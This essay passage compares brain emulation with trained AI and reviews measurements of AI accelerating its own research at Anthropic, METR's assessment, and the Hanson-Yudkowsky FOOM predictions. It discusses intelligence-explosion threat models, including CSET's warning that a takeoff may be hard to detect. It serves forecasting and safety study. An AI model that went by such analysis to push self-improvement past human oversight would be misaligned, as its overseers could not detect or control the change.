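Recent zebrafish mapping projects cost about $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the first worm map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling toward $1 by 2030. The cost halved about every five years from 1986 to 2025, but it would have to halve every nine months to reach $1 by 2030. Zebrafish are also a poor guide to the cost of mapping mammals, whose neurons have longer and more complicated branches to proofread.

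The case for such a steep fall depends on new methods. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The essay describes how new methods could produce the same map in about five years for $100 million. Researchers would expand the tissue to twenty times its size so that cheaper light microscopes could image it, and add proteins that give each neuron its own color. An AI program called PATHFINDER would then check the tracing at about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that speed, checking a mouse brain would take 6.5 million hours, or five years with 150 copies of the program running continuously. That is feasible, but nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain.

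A map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Before mapping the tissue, researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse for nearly 20 hours, making this a rare case of activity and wiring data from the same animal. People have proofread only a small fraction of the mapped neurons.

Computing power is less of an obstacle, at least for simple model neurons. Large clusters have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though without a real brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more, a model of the human brain would fit on 4,500 to 9,000 of today's best chips. Even if each chip rented for a dollar an hour, that would be too expensive for Hanson's scenario, because the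 cost would have to fall at least 150-fold to compete with a worker earning $30 an hour. More detailed model neurons would raise the cost further.

Recording neural activity may be the hardest part of brain emulation. Researchers can image a preserved brain over years, but they can record activity only from a living animal, and light and electrodes reach only a limited depth into tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. The largest mouse recordings measure a million neurons twice a second. At the same pace of improvement, recording every mouse neuron 200 times a second would take another 33 years, and doing the same for a human would take nearly 60. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to interfere well before then.

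Researchers have proposed a way to emulate a human brain without recording all of it. They would collect complete maps and recordings from worms, fish and flies, learn rules for inferring a neuron's behavior from its structure and chemistry, and apply them to mammals. So far, nobody has shown that such rules exist or that they would carry over from a fly to a person.

### Whether emulation could still come first

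Few people who work on emulation give a date for the first emulated human. According to the Asimov Press essay, whose author spent a year researching the subject, one is "likely in the next few decades", though not in the next few years. Januszewski and Jain, who map brains at Google, write only that modeling the human brain "remains out of reach". According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, many fly neuroscientists had thought that a true upload of even a fly was probably decades away. If they are right, the field would have to get from a fly to a human very quickly to meet the Asimov Press forecast.

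AI could speed up progress toward brain emulation. It has already automated most of the work of tracing neurons and might do the same for fitting models to data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so AI systems able to do neuroscience could greatly enlarge that workforce.

The extra researchers would still need data. Under the Wellcome Trust's plan, imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, even if AI did all the tracing instantly. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take about 54,000 microscopes. Faster instruments could greatly reduce that number, and AI might help design them, but somebody would still have to build them and experiment on living animals.

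Emulation could come first if AI stalled below human level for several decades while specialized tools such as PATHFINDER kept improving. But an AI that can design microscopes, plan experiments and discover how neurons work from their structure can probably also do much of the research on its own successors. If emulation has to wait for such an AI, it will follow the transition that Hanson expected it to cause. Some people in the field already seem to expect this order. Eon Systems describes its goal as emulation that would let people flourish in a world with superintelligence, and the Asimov Press author, who first hoped that emulation would make AI safer, has become less sure because AI is developing so fast.

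## Measurements of AI contributing to AI research

Trained AI systems, unlike brain emulations, already do part of the research on their successors, and the companies that build them have started to measure how much. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first five rows below are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last is from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports figures Anthropic released in September 2026.

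| Measure | Earlier | Later | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Traced lines in its codebase |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Counted lines |
| Speedup of a small training program | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | Timed the program |
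| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Had Claude judge the sessions |
| Better next step than the researcher's, at selected moments | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Had Claude judge with hindsight |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Had its own models rate internal records |

### The share of the work

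Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's working codebase. Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative, since it can't trace every line and a program generated some of the rest. But it also thinks the eightfold rise in output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the rise measures the quantity of code and not its quality. An engineer who tells Claude what to build and checks the result may make every important choice without writing any code.

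The R&D Automation Index, in the last row, is meant to allow for this. Anthropic rates research and engineering work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution.

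Outsiders can't check how Anthropic distinguished collaborating from leading. The definition of leading also doesn't specify how much of a person's time the supervision takes, which greatly affects the pace of research. Still, a shift toward more lenient ratings by the company's models would have to be large to account for the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform that August. Hanson and Shulman expected brain emulation to make workers this easy to copy. Trained AI systems have done so first, though they still need supervision.

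OpenAI made a similar claim in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

### Tests on research tasks

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. If the original program took an hour, Claude Opus 4's version would take about 20 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview's just over one minute. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to get the original down to 15 minutes. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that nobody should expect similar savings in real training runs.

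Yudkowsky's optimizing compiler stopped improving after one round because it could apply only the optimizations it already had. Successive Claude models find speedups that earlier ones missed. But the program they speed up in the test doesn't train Claude, so the test shows an ability that self-improvement would need, not a completed round of self-improvement.

Anthropic also had a team of AI agents work on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The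 agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to work on remains the weaker skill. To test it, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 42% of the time, which would make it useful for a second opinion but not good enough to replace the researcher.

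### How fast AI has been improving

If AI contributes significantly to AI research, AI systems should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several types of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies introduced these models in 2024, when AI still wrote little of their code. Acceleration alone is therefore not evidence of self-improvement, because human researchers can also cause it by finding a better method.

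By September 2026, there was little sign of a further acceleration in public models. The best models had been gaining roughly 15 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index for two years. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published that month, Ramez Naam argued that AI was improving, but no faster than before. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports tests of the model, Anthropic likewise found no sustained doubling of the pace of improvement due to AI. It did estimate a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

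A one-time jump in AI capability is hard to distinguish from faster growth until some time has passed. Suppose AI scores have been rising by 15 points a year. If a new model adds 6 points at once and growth then continues at 15 points a year, scores will reach the same level after five and a half months as they would if growth had risen to 28 points a year without a jump. After that, the faster growth produces higher scores. Estimates made soon after a jump also depend heavily on the date chosen for the change. After testing Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, Anthropic calculated that growth had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, the next major model.

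The best evidence on the question came in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Their main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to the report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

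METR had access to unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. Zvi thinks the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. If Zvi is right, Naam's conclusion was reasonable given the evidence he had, but it had already stopped being true inside Anthropic.

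METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused just over half of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, other changes alone would have raised the pace to almost 1.45, so AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If AI caused the whole rise, the factor is 1.9. Even the lower figure is a measurable effect of AI on its own development, but neither figure shows that the effect will keep growing without outside help.

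Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on November 10, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and should not count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

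Other researchers can't fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding also concerns "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Progress on those tasks could double while the judgment needed to choose a research direction improved much more slowly. But METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so the company had not simply been exaggerating.

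### Why most of the work can mean a modest change in pace

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the index shows. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By the autumn, the average estimate among users of the company's best internal model was about twelve times as much.

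Part of the difference is probably error. In a review of what surveys can show, METR (2026) reported that people had overestimated AI's time savings by an average of 40 percentage points, the size of error someone makes by believing AI cut their working time by 20% when it added 20%. In a review of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and finer-grained answer choices.

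Unlike surveys, controlled experiments now tend to underestimate how much AI helps. In an update on its study of software developers, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of them were leaving some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. These are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most, so the study probably underestimates its benefit. Surveys are still useful for comparing one model with the next if people exaggerate about as much each time.

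The other part of the difference comes from the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a project takes ten days, six for writing code and four for deciding what to try and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 4.75 days and the researcher finishes about twice as many projects. Even if coding took no time, the other four days would remain, so the researcher could finish at most two and a half times as many. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff now have more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

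Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output would increase if they produced eight times as much code, of the same quality and concision as before. Output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). He presents this as his own opinion, says some colleagues disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

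Doubling each researcher's output would still not double the pace of AI progress. When researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their effort may speed up software progress by only about 50%, as in the growth models. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and computing power for the rest, the overall pace then rises by 25%. Writing eight times as much code could therefore speed up AI progress by only 25%. On the same assumptions, AI would have to multiply research effort by about 5.6 to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. That is far more than Kwa's minimum but less than half of what the staff report, so the three figures conflict less than they first appear to.

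### Whether the two changes came together

Learning programs ran on computers for decades before they did any noticeable part of the work on their successors. So far, then, minds have not moved to silicon and begun to redesign themselves in the same change, as they do in the argument that AI breaks with every earlier transition. EURISKO, which revised some of its own rules around 1980, was an early exception, but it stalled. For most of the history of AI, people designed the learning methods, wrote the code and chose the experiments.

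AI's contribution then grew gradually. At Anthropic, early chatbots wrote short pieces of code for engineers to copy, later systems edited whole files, and current agents run programs and delegate hours of work to other agents. AI systems also help produce training data for later ones, which Genewein and colleagues consider a possible form of recursive improvement that is plausibly already under way. People have been involved at every stage, and more than one company has gone through these stages. This differs from a single machine suddenly gaining the ability to rewrite itself, although Yudkowsky's argument never depended on the first AI having that ability.

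A weaker version of the claim still holds if "together" means that the two changes act together, whenever each began. Thirty thousand agents could not take part in redesigning their successors if each needed a body and twenty years of schooling. The long delay is no objection to this version, because silicon only made redesign possible.

The main reply to the evidence of gradual change is that a gradual process can still cross a threshold. An operator could move Yudkowsky's chain reaction in tiny steps from dying out to growing. Automation is similar because the work left to people limits the overall speed. Automating the first half of the work doubles that limit, and so does going from 98% to 99%, which raises it from 50 to 100 times the original speed. Years of slow gains in the share of work automated could still end in a very rapid change.

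This reply is correct, so the modest effects seen so far can't rule out an explosion. But it doesn't make one likely, because the last few percent may be the hardest to automate, and the returns to research may be too low even when AI does everything. The evidence on both points is thin. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself, but was getting stronger.

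It also might not be obvious at the time that a threshold had been crossed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance and hard to rule out. It describes the existing evidence as insufficient for forecasting and notes that almost all of it depends on what companies choose to release.

### How the 2008 predictions have fared

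Hanson and Yudkowsky also predicted how AI would develop before any takeoff, and some of these predictions can now be scored. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum post written about fifteen years after the debate began, reviews them and finds Hanson slightly ahead.

| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | Verdict in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-entered store of facts, a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky, clearly |
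| Would emulation or other AI come first? | Other AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Could different AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No, their designs would differ too much | Yes, as designs became standard | Hanson, clearly |
| Would an improvement to one AI project help others? | Generally not | Yes | Hanson, clearly |
| Did progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power, with a large store of knowledge | Hanson, clearly |
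| Would AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less, given the right design | Yes, a great deal | Too close to call |
| Would progress come from a few deep insights or many small ones? | About ten insights, perhaps fewer | Many small ones | Probably Hanson |

Yudkowsky was furthest off on computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. But the rapid progress that began in 2012 came largely from running older kinds of neural network on far more powerful hardware. According to the post, someone who believed Yudkowsky would have found that decade very surprising.

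The evidence is mixed on how much AI needs to learn from human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. Language models are far more general, but they learn from a large part of what people have written, which fits Hanson's view better.

Several commenters disputed the verdicts. One would have sided with Yudkowsky on the question about sharing, because developers can train one language model on another's outputs but can't move knowledge directly between them. Another also sided with Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything. One commenter thought only a few results were beyond dispute: Yudkowsky was right that AI might come soon and that one design would handle many kinds of task, and Hanson was right about the importance of computing power, huge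 investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world.

The scoring depends on which predictions one reader chose from a 700-page book and how much weight each deserves. It also doesn't settle the central dispute, because none of the predictions was about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving itself. The predictions are more relevant to whether a single project could pull far ahead. A project that needs enormous amounts of hardware can't grow unnoticed in a basement, and a project whose discoveries work equally well in other companies' systems can lose its lead if someone leaks them or an employee leaves.

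Secrecy could still protect a leading company. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that they kept rivals from learning what was driving the speedup. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he described publication as "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Publication would help rivals only if they could use the methods, as Hanson expected they could. But the redactions show that a company may withhold its methods even when they would transfer easily, and Hanson gave little weight to that possibility in forecasting a widely shared takeoff.

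In its argument for fast self-improvement, Anthropic reasons that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Hanson had a similar view of innovation, and in 2008 he thought that the need for countless small improvements would stop any small team from racing ahead. Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because its agents are good at making small, testable improvements. If both are right about where progress comes from, the leading team no longer needs a large outside community to supply the improvements, though it does need enough computing power to test them.

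### What experts expect

In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave an "about even chance" that one argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Under this argument, once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The respondents had no measurements of AI doing AI research to rely on, so their answers mainly show that the idea was not fringe among specialists.

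In May 2026 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, made a more specific forecast, giving a chance of over 60% that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Clark can see data that outsiders can't, but he also helps run a company that was preparing to go public by the autumn, and investors may pay more for its shares if it seems close to such a breakthrough. Even if he is right, a takeoff need not follow, because the successor might be only slightly better.

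Short-range forecasts are more informative because they can soon be checked against what happened. Zvi reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's estimate was well above both. Two surprises in the same direction are a reason to distrust forecasts of very slow change over the next year or two, but they are little help in predicting whether the acceleration will continue after that.

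Other forecasts extend a recent trend. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete about half the time, and Anthropic estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. If the trend holds, Anthropic expects that in 2027 AI could manage tasks that take a person weeks. But Mythos Preview had already reached the upper end of what METR could measure, so checking the forecast will require new, longer tests. Even after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret it.
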